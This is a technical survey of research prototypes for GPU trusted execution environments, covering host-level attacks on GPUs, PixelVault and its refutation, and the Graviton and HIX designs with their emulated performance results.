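# Research prototypes of GPU trusted execution environments, the attacks they exposed, and how shipping products compare

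## How a GPU is driven and what an attacker on the host can reach

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor with many small cores that run the same program on different data at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but GPUs now do much of the work of training and running machine-learning models, often in a cloud provider's data centre and on data the provider doesn't own. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware-enforced isolation that protects code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. CPUs had TEEs years before GPUs did. In their survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) credit a 2018 design called Graviton with starting the work on GPUs. Other research prototypes followed, and NVIDIA later built a confidential-computing mode into its Hopper generation of chips.

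Nearly all of this research considers a privileged attacker, someone who controls the host machine's operating system, drivers and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). This could be a dishonest administrator at the cloud company or an intruder who has exploited a flaw in the operating system. How much the attacker can reach depends on how a GPU receives its work.

### The parts and the paths between them

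An application reaches the GPU through two layers of software, the runtime and the GPU driver. The runtime is a library inside the application's process that turns each call into GPU commands. On NVIDIA hardware, it is part of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. The driver runs on the host with operating-system privileges, allocates GPU memory and submits work. On the card, a command processor fetches commands and passes them to a compute engine, which runs programs, or to a copy engine, which moves data. A program that runs on the GPU is called a GPU kernel and is unrelated to an operating system kernel.

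Most server GPUs are separate cards on the PCI Express (PCIe) bus, which carries two kinds of traffic. With memory-mapped input/output (MMIO), the CPU reads and writes the card's registers and memory through ordinary addresses. With direct memory access (DMA), the card reads or writes host memory without the CPU. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, the 2019 paper by Jang, Tang and colleagues behind the HIX prototype, traces the MMIO route. The CPU translates the program's virtual address into a physical one, which a system address map marks as belonging to a device. The PCIe root complex, the part of the CPU package that routes traffic to PCIe devices, then wraps the request in a packet and forwards it according to routing registers that the machine's firmware filled in at boot. For DMA, an IOMMU can translate and restrict the addresses a device uses.

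### One matrix multiplication, from allocation to result

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) uses a short CUDA program as an example. The program multiplies an M × N matrix A by an N × K matrix B and stores the product in an M × K matrix C. Suppose A holds private records and B holds model weights that their owner wants to keep secret.

The program's first CUDA call creates a context, which consists of the program's address space on the GPU and the associated memory and state. Commands can reach the GPU only through a channel, a command queue tied to one address space, so every context needs at least one. To create a channel, the driver allocates a channel descriptor and a set of page tables in GPU memory. The page tables translate the program's virtual addresses into physical ones, in pages of 4 KB or 128 KB. The driver then writes the address of the top-level page table into the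 descriptor, and the address of the descriptor into a control area on the card. Host software makes all of these writes over the PCIe bus, and an ordinary GPU keeps no record of its own of who owns each page.

Next, the runtime sets aside a DMA buffer in host memory and loads the compiled multiplication kernel by reserving GPU memory for its code and constants and copying them there. The program also requests GPU memory for A, B and C. For each request, the driver chooses a range of virtual addresses and the physical pages behind it, then writes the mapping into the page tables. An attacker who controls the driver can also map a page holding part of A into the address space of a channel the attacker owns. An ordinary kernel on that channel can then read the victim's data. Graviton addresses this by making the GPU itself check page ownership.

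The program then copies A and B to the card. The data sits unencrypted in the DMA buffer until the copy engine fetches it. The buffer is the easiest point of attack because it is ordinary host memory, which anyone who controls the operating system can read or change without knowing anything about GPUs.

The copy and every later step require commands. The runtime writes a group of commands into a command buffer, records the group's size and position in a second buffer (the ring buffer), and then updates the card's PUT register over MMIO. This update causes the command processor to fetch the group and then advance a matching register, GET. The driver allocated both buffers, so the attacker can edit their contents before the fetch.

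The launch command contains the address of the kernel's code, the point where execution starts, the number and grouping of threads, and the parameters, which here are pointers to the three matrices and the sizes M, N and K. If an attacker changes the code address, the GPU runs a different program on the same private data. Changing N instead makes the multiplication finish with a wrong answer, and the user has no sign that anything happened.

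While the kernel runs, all three matrices are unencrypted in GPU memory. The attacker can read them directly over MMIO or, if several programs share the GPU, submit a hostile kernel. When the kernel finishes, C returns through the same exposed DMA buffer, and the program releases its GPU memory.

The attacker has two further powers that are not tied to any single step. The first is control of the system address map, which Jang and colleagues include in their attacker model. It lets the attacker redirect traffic meant for the GPU before it arrives, an attack HIX was designed to block. The second is the ability to time the work. The host handles the PUT updates and receives the GPU's completion signals, so the attacker can see when each piece of work starts and ends even without being able to read its content. This is a side channel, which leaks information through timing, sizes or access patterns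 instead of the data itself. Volos and colleagues and Jang and colleagues both leave side channels out of scope, while a later prototype, Telekine, focuses mainly on timing.

Both teams also exclude denial of service, which is reasonable because whoever runs the machine can always switch it off. They differ on physical access. Volos and colleagues assume an attacker who can tap the PCIe bus and the host's memory bus, but they trust memory inside the GPU package because the links between the chips there are extremely hard to probe. Jang and colleagues do not defend against physical attacks on the bus and the card because they wanted to leave the GPU unmodified.

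The IOMMU protects host memory from devices but does not protect GPU memory. The operating system configures it, so a privileged attacker can too. Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* that even its protection of host memory could be bypassed. They added a mapping to host memory, let the GPU use it once so that the IOMMU cached it, and then deleted the mapping from the IOMMU's tables. On a machine with only an idle network connection, the cached copy still worked after 24 hours, when they stopped the test. Streaming video at 480p cut that to about a minute, though a GPU program that accessed the mapping every minute kept it cached for an hour. The attack needed operating-system privilege briefly for setup, but afterwards an unprivileged GPU program could keep reading host memory through a mapping that no longer appeared in the IOMMU's tables.

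### Why a CPU enclave does not protect the GPU's share of the work

CPUs already had defenses against a privileged attacker, including the enclave, which is one protected program or region inside a TEE. In Intel's SGX, the best-known version, the processor blocks all outside software from the enclave's memory and encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves the chip for main memory. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for this protection to hold, and designers try to keep it small. Enclaves require programmers to split an application into trusted and untrusted parts. Newer CPU features avoid this by protecting a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, from the hypervisor that runs it. Wang and Oswald list AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA as examples.

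A remote user also needs evidence that the enclave is real, which remote attestation provides. The hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint, or measurement, of the enclave's initial code and data and signs it with a key that only a genuine processor holds. The user sends secrets only after verifying the signature and confirming that the measurement matches the expected value.

Running the matrix program inside a CPU enclave protects A and B only while they stay there. To multiply them on the GPU, the program has to copy them out to the DMA buffer, and after that every attack in the walkthrough works as before. Volos and colleagues say of their own example that a privileged attacker easily recovers the matrices and the result even when the application runs in a CPU enclave.

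Encrypting the matrices first is not enough to protect them on an ordinary GPU. The enclave would use authenticated encryption, which also detects changes to the data, and the DMA buffer would become a bounce buffer, unprotected memory that holds only encrypted data. But the GPU cannot multiply encrypted numbers, so it needs the key and a decryption program, and both arrive through the untrusted driver. Once the matrices are decrypted in GPU memory, the attacker can still read them over MMIO. The enclave also cannot tell a real GPU from host software that imitates one unless the GPU provides its own attestation.

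A confidential virtual machine helps somewhat because the guest's GPU driver can move inside the protected boundary, but the hypervisor remains outside and still controls which device the virtual machine gets. *SoK* (Schneider, Masti and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 31 TEE designs, divides the problem into two requirements. The first is a trusted path, so that nobody can read or alter what passes between enclave and device. The second is that a device that computes on data in the clear, as a GPU does, must also isolate that data internally, whereas an encrypted disk needs only the trusted path.

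### Data left behind in GPU memory

Some of the earliest evidence that GPUs did not isolate data came from unprivileged attacks. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) studied what happens to a program's data once the program has finished with it. NVIDIA's documentation did not specify whether the driver cleared released memory, and the driver was closed source, so they tested two generations of GPU, Fermi and Kepler, as black boxes. They found three leaks using only standard CUDA instructions.

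One leak was in global memory, the card's large main memory, where A, B and C would sit. Another was in shared memory, a store of some tens of kilobytes beside each group of cores. The third came from registers, the small, fast storage that each thread uses for its working values. When a kernel needs more registers than the hardware has, the excess spills into global memory, which gave a program a way to read another's data. In a case study on a publicly available GPU implementation of the AES cipher, the global memory leak exposed both the plaintext and the encryption key.

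*A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) reports that an attacker can recover all of a victim's global memory by allocating the same amount after the victim's process ends. The next person to use the card after the matrix program might therefore have found the private records by requesting a block of the right size. To recover shared memory, the attacker's process must run on the GPU before the victim's ends. The survey also cites work in which leftover data survived a GPU reset and was removed only by a hard reboot of the machine.

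Di Pietro and colleagues suspected that NVIDIA didn't clear GPU memory after each kernel because doing so takes time and the company sold these cards for fast computation. They also pointed to a structural weakness that fixing individual bugs would not remove. Once data moves to the card, the GPU driver takes over the operating system's job of keeping programs apart, and outsiders had examined GPU drivers far less closely than operating systems. Clearing memory would stop the leak to the next user, but it would not stop an attacker who controls the driver.

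### PixelVault: keys inside a GPU

In 2014, Vasiliadis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues proposed in *PixelVault* to keep a web server's cryptographic keys on an ordinary graphics card, so that a full compromise of the host would not reveal them. Their table of GPU memories lists global memory as unprotected and notes that a later kernel in the same context can read data left in shared memory. They rated only registers as fully protected, because in their tests the hardware set every register to zero whenever a new kernel started.

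PixelVault keeps its master key only in GPU registers. The other keys are stored encrypted in global memory, and the GPU decrypts each one into registers when a request needs it. A single kernel starts while the machine is still in a trusted state, then runs indefinitely, polling a region of host memory for new requests. Its encryption routines take up about 7 KB each, small enough to fit in the GPU's instruction cache, so after loading them PixelVault erases the code from GPU memory, where an attacker could have altered it. GPUs of that time did not interrupt a running kernel to make room for another, so the paper argued that an attacker could kill PixelVault but would destroy the key in doing so. The paper reports that NVIDIA's debugger, attached with full administrator rights, could not access the registers.

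Three years later, Zhu and colleagues disproved PixelVault's assumption that nobody could replace the code of a running kernel once it was in the instruction cache. They found MMIO registers, some of them undocumented, that flush the cache, and tested them on a kernel that added matrices. Overwriting the kernel's instructions in GPU memory had no effect at first, as expected from PixelVault's design, but after a flush the kernel began to subtract. Locating the code in memory took 3.1 seconds, so a job shorter than that would escape the attack, but a continuously running service would not.

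Zhu and colleagues also used a modified debugger to read registers after a kernel had ended, which worked as long as a second kernel from the same process was still running. PixelVault used one command stream for its kernel and another for data transfers, which let an attacker start that second kernel. The simplest attack required no modifications. PixelVault ran on CUDA 4.2, whose debugger could not stop a running kernel unless the programmer had compiled it for debugging. CUDA 5.0 removed this restriction, and they attached the debugger to a running AES kernel and read its key from the registers.

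These demonstrations used stand-in kernels rather than PixelVault itself, and the code replacement was done on a Fermi card with open-source drivers. These limits do little to rescue the design, because PixelVault's security depended on every one of its assumptions, and its own threat model gives the attacker all the privileges the attacks require. Volos and colleagues, drawing on this refutation and other work, add two more faults: the GPU did not clear memory pages on allocation, and an attacker could access register contents by launching a kernel on the victim's own channel. Channels separate address spaces from one another, so they don't protect against a kernel launched on the same channel.

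Zhu and colleagues blame an unclear and shifting boundary between GPU hardware and GPU software. The missing debugger feature was a gap in one release of CUDA that the next release filled, though it had looked like a property of the chip. NVIDIA had also never documented that registers start at zero. Zhu and colleagues concluded that GPUs have no place in a TCB. The first designers to follow them did put the GPU in the TCB, but they changed hardware to do so. Graviton modifies the GPU's command processor, and HIX modifies the CPU and the PCIe root complex.

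## Graviton: the GPU enforces ownership of its memory

In Graviton, the driver still chooses where to allocate GPU memory, but only the command processor can write page tables, and it checks each request against its own record of who owns which page. Volos and colleagues presented the design in October 2018. Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* later listed their paper as one of two in which the company's researchers set out their vision of confidential GPUs.

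Volos and colleagues single out page aliasing as an attack that is hard to stop without new hardware. In this attack, the driver also maps a victim's page into the attacker's address space. Hardware could prevent this by giving each channel a fixed share of memory, but that would leave memory idle and stop a program's own channels from sharing data efficiently. SGX prevents aliasing on CPUs by checking ownership during address translation, but GPUs are too sensitive to translation delays for that. Graviton checks ownership only when a page table changes, so it leaves the cores, memory controller and translation hardware unmodified.

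### The attacker and the trusted parts

Graviton is designed to withstand a privileged attacker who can also tap the PCIe bus and the host's memory bus. The TCB includes the CPU package with its TEE, the GPU package with its memory and firmware, and the GPU runtime, which runs in a CPU enclave, but not the GPU driver. Under these assumptions, the attacker should be unable to read or alter the program's code, data and commands, or interfere with the computation on the GPU.

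Volos and colleagues exclude side channels, noting that efficient countermeasures remained an open problem. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues later criticised GPU TEE proposals for leaving side channels open. Denial of service is also out of scope, so the GPU lets a driver forcibly take back a victim's memory, but erases the contents first.

Wang and Oswald's claim that Graviton avoids the need for a CPU-side TEE such as SGX holds for the GPU's half of the design, which has its own keys and attestation. But the program's keys must also be stored where the attacker can't read them. Volos and colleagues assume they are kept either in a CPU enclave or on a machine on the user's own premises, so a program running in a cloud needs an enclave.

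### Why the design trusts memory inside the package

Trusting the GPU's own memory helps a lot to keep the design's overhead low. A CPU's main memory sits outside the processor package, so an attacker can probe the copper traces that connect the two across the circuit board. By 2018, server GPUs had moved to stacked memory inside the same package as the processor, connected through a silicon interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring. Even an attacker holding the card would have to open the package to probe those wires.

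Graviton trusts the memory inside the GPU package. Otherwise, it would need to encrypt that memory and maintain a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that reveals any change. Both would use capacity and bandwidth, which GPU programs already compete for. The paper acknowledges only one weakness in this argument, that whoever assembles the package could insert a malicious chip between the processor and the memory. It leaves that attack to other researchers.

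NVIDIA's later products mostly follow the same reasoning. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that Hopper and Blackwell chips restrict who can read on-package memory but don't encrypt its contents, because encrypting every access would add too much overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the Blackwell B100 does encrypt its memory, but no cloud provider then offered that chip in confidential mode, and the study measured only the older H100. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) fit the *CloakLM* account better, because they list encrypted memory traffic for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory chips, but nothing similar for the B200.

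The argument covers probing but not Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUThor* (2026) considers an unprivileged attacker who uses Rowhammer to corrupt GPU page tables on NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 memory. Graviton keeps its page tables and ownership records in GPU memory, so a flipped bit could change a mapping without any command for the GPU to check. This weakness is possible but not demonstrated, because Graviton assumes stacked memory rather than GDDR6.

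### Setting up a secure context

In the matrix program example, the runtime inside the CPU enclave creates a secure context, which is a set of GPU resources bound to a public and private key pair that the runtime holds. Before it can do this, the runtime must verify that it is communicating with a real GPU and establish a shared key with it that stays hidden from the driver.

The proof starts with a secret endorsement key, which the manufacturer burns into the GPU's fuses at the factory. At every boot, the GPU generates a fresh attestation key and signs its public half with the endorsement key. The driver forwards the signed key to a certificate authority, which checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and issues a certificate. The driver can safely carry these messages because it can't forge them.

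The runtime then gives its public key to the driver, which asks the GPU for a secure channel. The command processor generates a channel encryption key, encrypts it with the runtime's public key, and returns it in a signed statement called a quote. The quote also contains a hash of the public key, the firmware version, and flags that show whether debugging and preemption are on. The runtime checks the certificate and the signature, then confirms that the hash matches its own public key. A mismatch would reveal that the driver had substituted a different key. The runtime decrypts the channel key only after these checks succeed.

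From here on, the runtime encrypts every group of commands with AES-GCM, a standard form of authenticated encryption, and both sides count the messages. Authentication fails if an attacker edits the command buffer. It also fails if the attacker drops, repeats or reorders commands, because the counts no longer match. The driver can therefore no longer change N in the launch command unnoticed.

The debugger attack on PixelVault fails against Graviton for a related reason. The attack needed control of the GPU runtime, which Graviton keeps inside the enclave, where the attacker cannot turn on debugging.

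### Four rules, three regions and an ownership table

Volos and colleagues define isolation through four invariants, conditions that must hold at all times. Let P be a physical page that holds sensitive data and belongs to a secure context C:

- No channel of another context can have P in its address space.
- Nobody can unmap P without authorisation from the holder of C's channel key.
- Untrusted software on the host cannot access P over MMIO.
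- P no longer holds C's data when another context receives it.

Sensitive data here means all code and data the program places in its secure context. It also includes the channel descriptors and page tables of every channel on the card, secure or not, because anyone who could rewrite a page table could bypass the other protections.

Graviton divides GPU memory into three regions to enforce the rule about MMIO. The host can read and write the unprotected region as before, and the driver uses it for harmless objects such as the buffers that synchronise the CPU and GPU. The driver can decide where objects go in the protected region, but only the GPU's engines can access their contents. Neither the host nor the GPU's engines can access the hidden region, where the command processor keeps its own records, including the channel keys.

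Simple range checks in the PCIe controller and the command processor are enough to implement the regions. Untrusted host software sets the regions' sizes at start-up, so a hostile administrator could make the protected region too small to be useful, but this would only deny service.

The hidden region also holds the ownership table, which Volos and colleagues call the Protected Memory Metadata. It has one entry for each 4 KB page of protected memory. Each entry records which channel owns the page, whether the page is free or mapped, how many channels use it, and whether it is locked, meaning that only the owner can authorise its removal. Another field lets the command processor look up a physical page's virtual address, and a final field counts the entries in use when the page holds a page table.

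The table is small. Assuming 8 bytes per entry and a card with 6 GB of memory:

6 GB ÷ 4 KB = 1,572,864 pages

1,572,864 × 8 bytes = 12 MB

That is about 0.2% of the card's memory, and the share stays the same on larger cards, so a GPU with 80 GB would need 160 MB.

### The five commands

The driver can no longer write page tables itself, so it needs a way to request changes. Graviton adds five commands for this.

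CH_CREATE sets up a channel. The driver supplies the address of a page directory (the top-level page table) and, for a secure channel, the runtime's public key. The command processor checks that the directory and the channel descriptor lie in free pages of the protected region. It then records the new channel as the owner of those pages, locks them if the channel is secure, and clears the directory so that no address translations the driver wrote earlier remain in it.

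CH_PDE attaches a lower-level page table to an entry in the directory. The table's pages must be free or already belong to the same context. The command processor clears a new table before use. The driver can detach an existing table only if the table is unlocked or has no entries left.

CH_PTE handles most routine memory management by mapping virtual addresses to physical pages. When the program requests memory for A, the driver picks a range of addresses and a set of pages and sends the list to the command processor. The command processor accepts each page if it is free or already belongs to the same context. It checks ownership by comparing hashes of the contexts' public keys. It then updates the page table and discards any outdated translations from the GPU's cache, a step the driver normally handles.

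The same command removes mappings. For a locked page, it requires a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the channel key can compute. The tag covers the channel number, virtual address and range size, and it depends on a counter so a tag cannot be reused.

Ownership checks alone would not stop a hostile driver from placing matrix A in unprotected memory, where MMIO can reach it, because a secure channel is allowed to use some unprotected pages for buffers that the host can read. CH_PTE therefore returns an authenticated summary of how many pages it mapped and how many of them are protected. The runtime checks this summary before it puts any data in those pages.

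The summary also contains a hash of the physical page addresses. A program can use several CUDA streams, which are separate queues of work that can overlap. Each stream has its own channel, and the channels share memory. When the program adds a stream, the runtime uses the hash to confirm that the driver gave the new stream the right pages.

CH_MEASURE computes a cryptographic fingerprint of a range of a channel's memory and authenticates it with the channel key. The runtime uses this fingerprint to confirm that code reached the GPU unaltered.

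CH_DESTROY closes a channel and frees its pages. The owner normally authorises this with a MAC, but a crashed program can't, and its memory would stay locked permanently. The command processor therefore also accepts the command without authorisation, in which case it clears the pages that no other channel uses before releasing them.

When a program frees memory normally, the runtime overwrites the pages with a small GPU kernel before it produces the MAC that allows the driver to unmap them. The rule about leftover data therefore depends partly on trusted software. A faulty runtime could leave data behind, but only its own program's.

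### Bootstrap channels

The driver has to send these commands over a channel, but a secure channel accepts only commands encrypted with a key the driver lacks. Graviton solves this with bootstrap channels, which the driver creates over MMIO as before, with their page tables in unprotected memory. The command processor watches for writes to the control area that register a new channel descriptor, and marks the channel as a bootstrap channel if the descriptor's address lies in the unprotected region.

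The driver fully controls a bootstrap channel, so the command processor restricts it in two ways. The channel cannot send work to the copy or compute engines, which the driver could otherwise use to read protected memory. It also cannot configure another bootstrap channel. Otherwise, an attacker could assign a victim's pages as a bootstrap channel's page tables and then write into them with CH_PDE and CH_PTE.

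### A driver tries to take a page

Suppose the matrix program owns channel 7 and physical page P holds part of A. A malicious driver runs its own program on channel 9 and wants to map P into that channel's address space. On an ordinary GPU, it would only need to write one page-table entry over PCIe.

With Graviton, the PCIe controller blocks that write because channel 9's page tables are also in protected memory. The driver has to send CH_PTE over a bootstrap channel to ask for P to be added to channel 9. The command processor looks up P and finds that it is already mapped and belongs to channel 7. It then compares the public-key hashes of the two contexts, finds that they differ, and rejects the command, leaving P in channel 7. The driver can read an error code from a register.

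The driver might then try to free P first by sending CH_PTE to remove it from channel 7. The ownership table shows that P is locked, so the command needs a MAC made with channel 7's key, which the driver doesn't have. The driver may have kept a valid MAC from an earlier release of memory, but the counter has increased since then, so the old MAC fails.

The driver could also try to detach the whole page table that contains the mapping, using CH_PDE, but this fails too because the table is locked and still has entries. CH_DESTROY works without authorisation, so the driver can use it to close channel 7 and get P back. However, the command processor erases the page first, so the attacker only ends the victim's job and gains an empty page.

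The published rules also allow a variant that Volos and colleagues do not work through. A public key is not secret, so the driver could create a new channel under the victim's key. The command processor would treat the channel as part of the victim's context and let the driver map P there. The driver still could not read P, because the new channel accepts only commands encrypted with the context's key. But channels in one context share that key and keep separate counters, so commands recorded on channel 7 might pass as valid if the driver replayed them on the new channel. Including the channel number in the encryption would prevent this. The MACs for unmapping include it, but Volos and colleagues do not specify whether command encryption does.

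### Getting data onto the card

A must also be protected on its way to the GPU's protected memory. Graviton uses the DMA buffer as a bounce buffer for encrypted data. After the card fetches the data, an ordinary GPU kernel called AuthDec decrypts it, so the copy engine needs no new hardware.

The GPU cannot decrypt anything until it has the AuthDec kernel, so the runtime copies the kernel over unencrypted, which is acceptable because its code is not secret. The runtime then uses CH_MEASURE to get a fingerprint of the copy on the GPU. If this matches the fingerprint that the runtime computed inside the enclave, nobody altered the kernel on the way.

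To send A, the runtime encrypts it inside the enclave with a fresh key and writes the result to the bounce buffer. It then sends an encrypted command for the copy engine to fetch the data into protected memory. A second encrypted command launches AuthDec, with the location of the data, the decryption key and the expected authentication tag as parameters. AuthDec computes the tag of the fetched data and compares it with the expected one. If the tags match, it decrypts A in place. If an attacker has changed even one byte in the bounce buffer, the check fails. The runtime sends the multiplication kernel to the card in the same way, and the result C comes back under the same protection.

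Because all of this is software, the runtime can switch to another cipher without new hardware, but it runs more slowly. Volos and colleagues say that programmers need only link an existing CUDA program against Graviton's version of the runtime. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) states instead that applications must be modified to use a secure interface. The original paper gives some support to both readings, since it describes protected versions of the standard calls but also names new ones, such as cudaSecureMalloc.

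### What the emulation measured

Nobody outside NVIDIA could reprogram the command processor of an existing card, so Volos and colleagues emulated their modified version in software. The software split each new command into 32-bit words and sent each word to the card as a series of existing commands that ended in an interrupt to the host. An interrupt handler read the word back from a register, reassembled the command, and carried out the checks and page-table changes over MMIO. The researchers tested two cards and published results for one, a GTX Titan Black with 2,880 cores and 6 GB of memory.

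In Graviton's prototype, the code that stood in for trusted hardware ran in the host's driver, which the design treats as hostile, so the prototype could measure the overhead of protection but could not provide it. Emulation overstates some of this overhead, because each lookup in the ownership table crosses the PCIe bus, whereas in real hardware it would stay on the card. But the results also leave out any overhead from SGX, because the application and runtime ran outside an enclave.

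Individual operations slowed down considerably:

| Operation | Ordinary GPU (ms) | Emulated Graviton (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Create a context | 77.65 | 252.63 |
| Load a module of GPU kernels | 1.72 | 85.27 |
| Allocate memory (small pages) | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Free memory (small pages) | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Copy 4 KB | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Copy 64 MB | 11.05 | 176.87 |

Generating an RSA key takes most of the time in creating a context, and a program usually creates a context only once. Allocation matters more for programs that constantly create and discard small objects, though Volos and colleagues expect real hardware to be much faster because it would need no interrupts.

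The copying slowdown is less likely to be an effect of emulation, since the encryption really ran on the CPU and GPU. Copying 64 MB took 16 times as long as normal, cutting the transfer rate from about 5.8 GB per second to less than 0.4. AES decryption on the GPU took 87.98 ms and SHA-3 hashing on the CPU took 51.79 ms, together almost four fifths of the total. Neither processor had built-in instructions for the algorithm it was running.

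Whole applications had less overhead because they spend much of their time computing on data already on the card. Across three benchmarks, the overhead ranged from 17% to 33%. It was 17% for a small image-recognition network trained on the Cifar-10 dataset. BlackScholes, a program that prices financial options, had 26% overhead, mostly from creating the context and loading code. Both happen at start-up, so they would add a smaller percentage to a longer run. An autoencoder trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits had 33% overhead because it does less computing for each byte it copies.

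The 17% figure depends on hardware that the test machine didn't have. Without it, the emulation slowed the Cifar-10 program by 73% during initialisation, 57% during testing and 53% during training. The network launches many short GPU kernels, and each secure launch added 9.2 microseconds. Authenticating commands made up 66% of the overhead in testing and 77% in training.

Volos and colleagues also estimated the effect of a hardware encryption engine in the command processor. They sent commands to the card unencrypted and inserted a delay based on the published speed of a commercial AES-GCM circuit, which cut decryption from 3 microseconds per launch to about 30 nanoseconds. With the engine, command authentication added an estimated 5% to 7% to the running time of testing and training, compared with 35% to 41% without it. Faster decryption explains only part of that drop, since decryption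 took about a third of the 9.2 microseconds. Part of the rest may have been the emulator's work in intercepting commands, which real hardware would also avoid, but the published breakdown is not detailed enough to confirm this. It was reasonable to assume such an engine, and the estimate is plausible, but the 17% figure is still a projection.

### Gaps that the authors admit

Graviton prevents the driver from compacting protected memory. A driver normally moves objects together from time to time to keep free space from fragmenting. It can't move objects that it can't read, and Graviton has no command to move them. Volos and colleagues accept that the protected region may become fragmented and leave hardware support for compaction to future work.

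The design also lacks demand paging, which loads data from host memory when a program first touches it, so data must be on the card before a kernel uses it. Support for kernels that create more threads as they run, and for work across several GPUs, is also left for later. Work across several GPUs would need protected communication between the cards as well as protected memory on each one.

Volos and colleagues also wanted to find out whether Graviton could work without a CPU enclave. The channel key, the checks on memory summaries and the encryption of data all depend on a runtime that the attacker can't enter, so a break in SGX would expose the program even if the GPU protected its pages. They said existing tools could move their software stack into SGX, but they had not yet done so. The complete system, combining the enclave with the modified command processor, therefore never ran.

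## HIX: the driver in an enclave, the PCIe path locked

Volos and colleagues changed the GPU's command processor. Jang and colleagues, who developed HIX in parallel and presented it in April 2019, changed the CPU instead. An unmodified GPU carries out any command that reaches it over the PCIe bus, so HIX tries to ensure that only one trusted program can send it commands.

HIX runs the GPU driver inside the GPU enclave, an extended SGX enclave. Each user's application runs in a separate user enclave, which sends requests to the GPU enclave to copy data and launch kernels. Only a small part of the driver stays in the operating system, for services such as assigning virtual addresses.

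Even with the driver in an enclave, the operating system controls the page tables and PCIe registers that determine where the driver's messages go. HIX therefore also changes the CPU package's page-table walker, which looks up address translations, and its PCIe root complex.

### Remapping the GPU's registers

In an MMIO remapping attack, the operating system edits the page table so that the driver's writes to the GPU go to ordinary memory, where the attacker can read and change them. The operating system can also map the GPU's registers into a process it controls and operate the card directly. Zhu and colleagues used such direct register access to replace the code of a running GPU kernel on a card from the Fermi generation, which HIX's tests also used.

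SGX already prevents remapping of an enclave's own memory. It records each protected page's virtual address in a table that no software can read. The CPU keeps recent address translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When a translation is missing, the page-table walker fetches it from the operating system's page tables, and SGX checks it against the hidden table before caching it. SGX does not do this for device registers, so HIX adds two instructions and two hidden tables that extend the check to the GPU.

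The first instruction, EGCREATE, creates the GPU enclave and ties it to one GPU, identified by its position on the PCIe bus. The CPU confirms that the card is real and that no other enclave owns it. It then stores the enclave's ID and the GPU's number in the GPU enclave control structure (GECS).

The second instruction, EGADD, registers the pairs of virtual and physical addresses that the enclave supplies for the driver to use. The CPU checks that each virtual address lies in the enclave's range and each physical address in the GPU's, which stops an attacker from registering a false pair. The CPU then stores valid pairs in the trusted GPU MMIO region (TGMR) table.

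After that, whenever software accesses the GPU's address range and the TLB has no translation, the page-table walker makes four comparisons:

1. The ID of the running enclave must match the GPU's owner in GECS.
2. The virtual address in the new entry must match the one the GPU enclave requested.
3. That virtual address must also match the one in TGMR.
4. The physical address in the new entry must match the one in TGMR.

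Suppose TGMR pairs virtual page V with G, a page of GPU registers. If the operating system changes V's entry to point to ordinary memory, the fourth comparison fails. If it maps G into its own process, the first comparison fails. In both cases the CPU denies the access. Translations already in the TLB need no further check, so most accesses run at normal speed.

Jang and colleagues do not say whether EGADD also clears translations that other processes cached before the enclave existed. If it does not, an attacker might keep using an old translation to reach the GPU, much as Zhu and colleagues kept using a deleted IOMMU mapping. Flushing the TLB during registration would prevent this.

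### Rerouting PCIe packets

Privileged software can rewrite the address ranges in the PCIe routing registers, so a message with the correct physical address can still go to the wrong device.

In their conference talk, Jang and colleagues illustrated the attack with a GPU at addresses 0x24 to 0x4f and an untrusted device at 0x04 to 0x0f. The attacker swaps the two ranges. The driver still writes to 0x24 and the address translation is still correct, so all four comparisons succeed, but the packet now goes to the untrusted device. The GPU enclave could even agree on a secret key with that device as if it were the GPU.

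HIX prevents this with MMIO lockdown, which EGCREATE switches on. Software changes a device's routing registers by sending a configuration packet through the root complex. The packet identifies the target device and register, so the root complex can recognise and discard packets that would change the address map. Locking device configuration later became part of a PCIe standard, TDISP.

Lockdown would also preserve any change the attacker made before it took effect. HIX therefore includes the routing registers' values in the GPU enclave's measurement, and the enclave checks the route to the GPU during initialisation.

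The paper describes the scope of the lockdown in two ways. In one passage, HIX freezes the registers of devices between the root complex and the GPU, and in another it rejects any change to the MMIO address map. Rejecting all changes to the map looks safer, because an attacker might otherwise give a device on another branch of the PCIe tree an address range that overlaps the GPU's.

Lockdown also blocks a legitimate operation. To find out how much address space a device needs, software writes all ones to its base address register and reads back the result, but the root complex would discard that write. Jang and colleagues suggest an exception for writes of all ones. Because this write overwrites the device's address, the exception would also have to allow software to write back the original address and no other, and keep the driver from using the card until the address is restored.

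### An emulated GPU

A privileged attacker can also write software that imitates a GPU and present it to the driver as a real card. If the driver accepts it, the user's data ends up in memory the attacker controls. Graviton guards against this with a secret key inside the GPU, but the cards HIX was designed for have no such key.

HIX relies on the root complex, which reports only physically attached devices, so EGCREATE rejects any device that exists only in software. MMIO lockdown then keeps the route to the real card fixed.

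The real card could still contain hostile code from before the enclave started, so the GPU enclave reads and measures the card's BIOS (its built-in start-up code) and then resets the GPU to remove any other programs. The operating system can't interfere with these steps because the enclave already has exclusive control of the card.

Zhu and colleagues had shown the danger of such code by loading hostile microcode onto one of the small auxiliary processors on an NVIDIA card, where it could read and write the host's memory. GPU drivers load fresh microcode each time they initialise a card, so the driver in HIX's enclave should replace anything an attacker left there.

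These checks establish that a card is physically present, but not that a particular manufacturer made it. A counterfeit card could return a copy of the correct BIOS. HIX excludes physical attacks, so this is consistent with its threat model, but a remote customer has to trust whoever installed the hardware.

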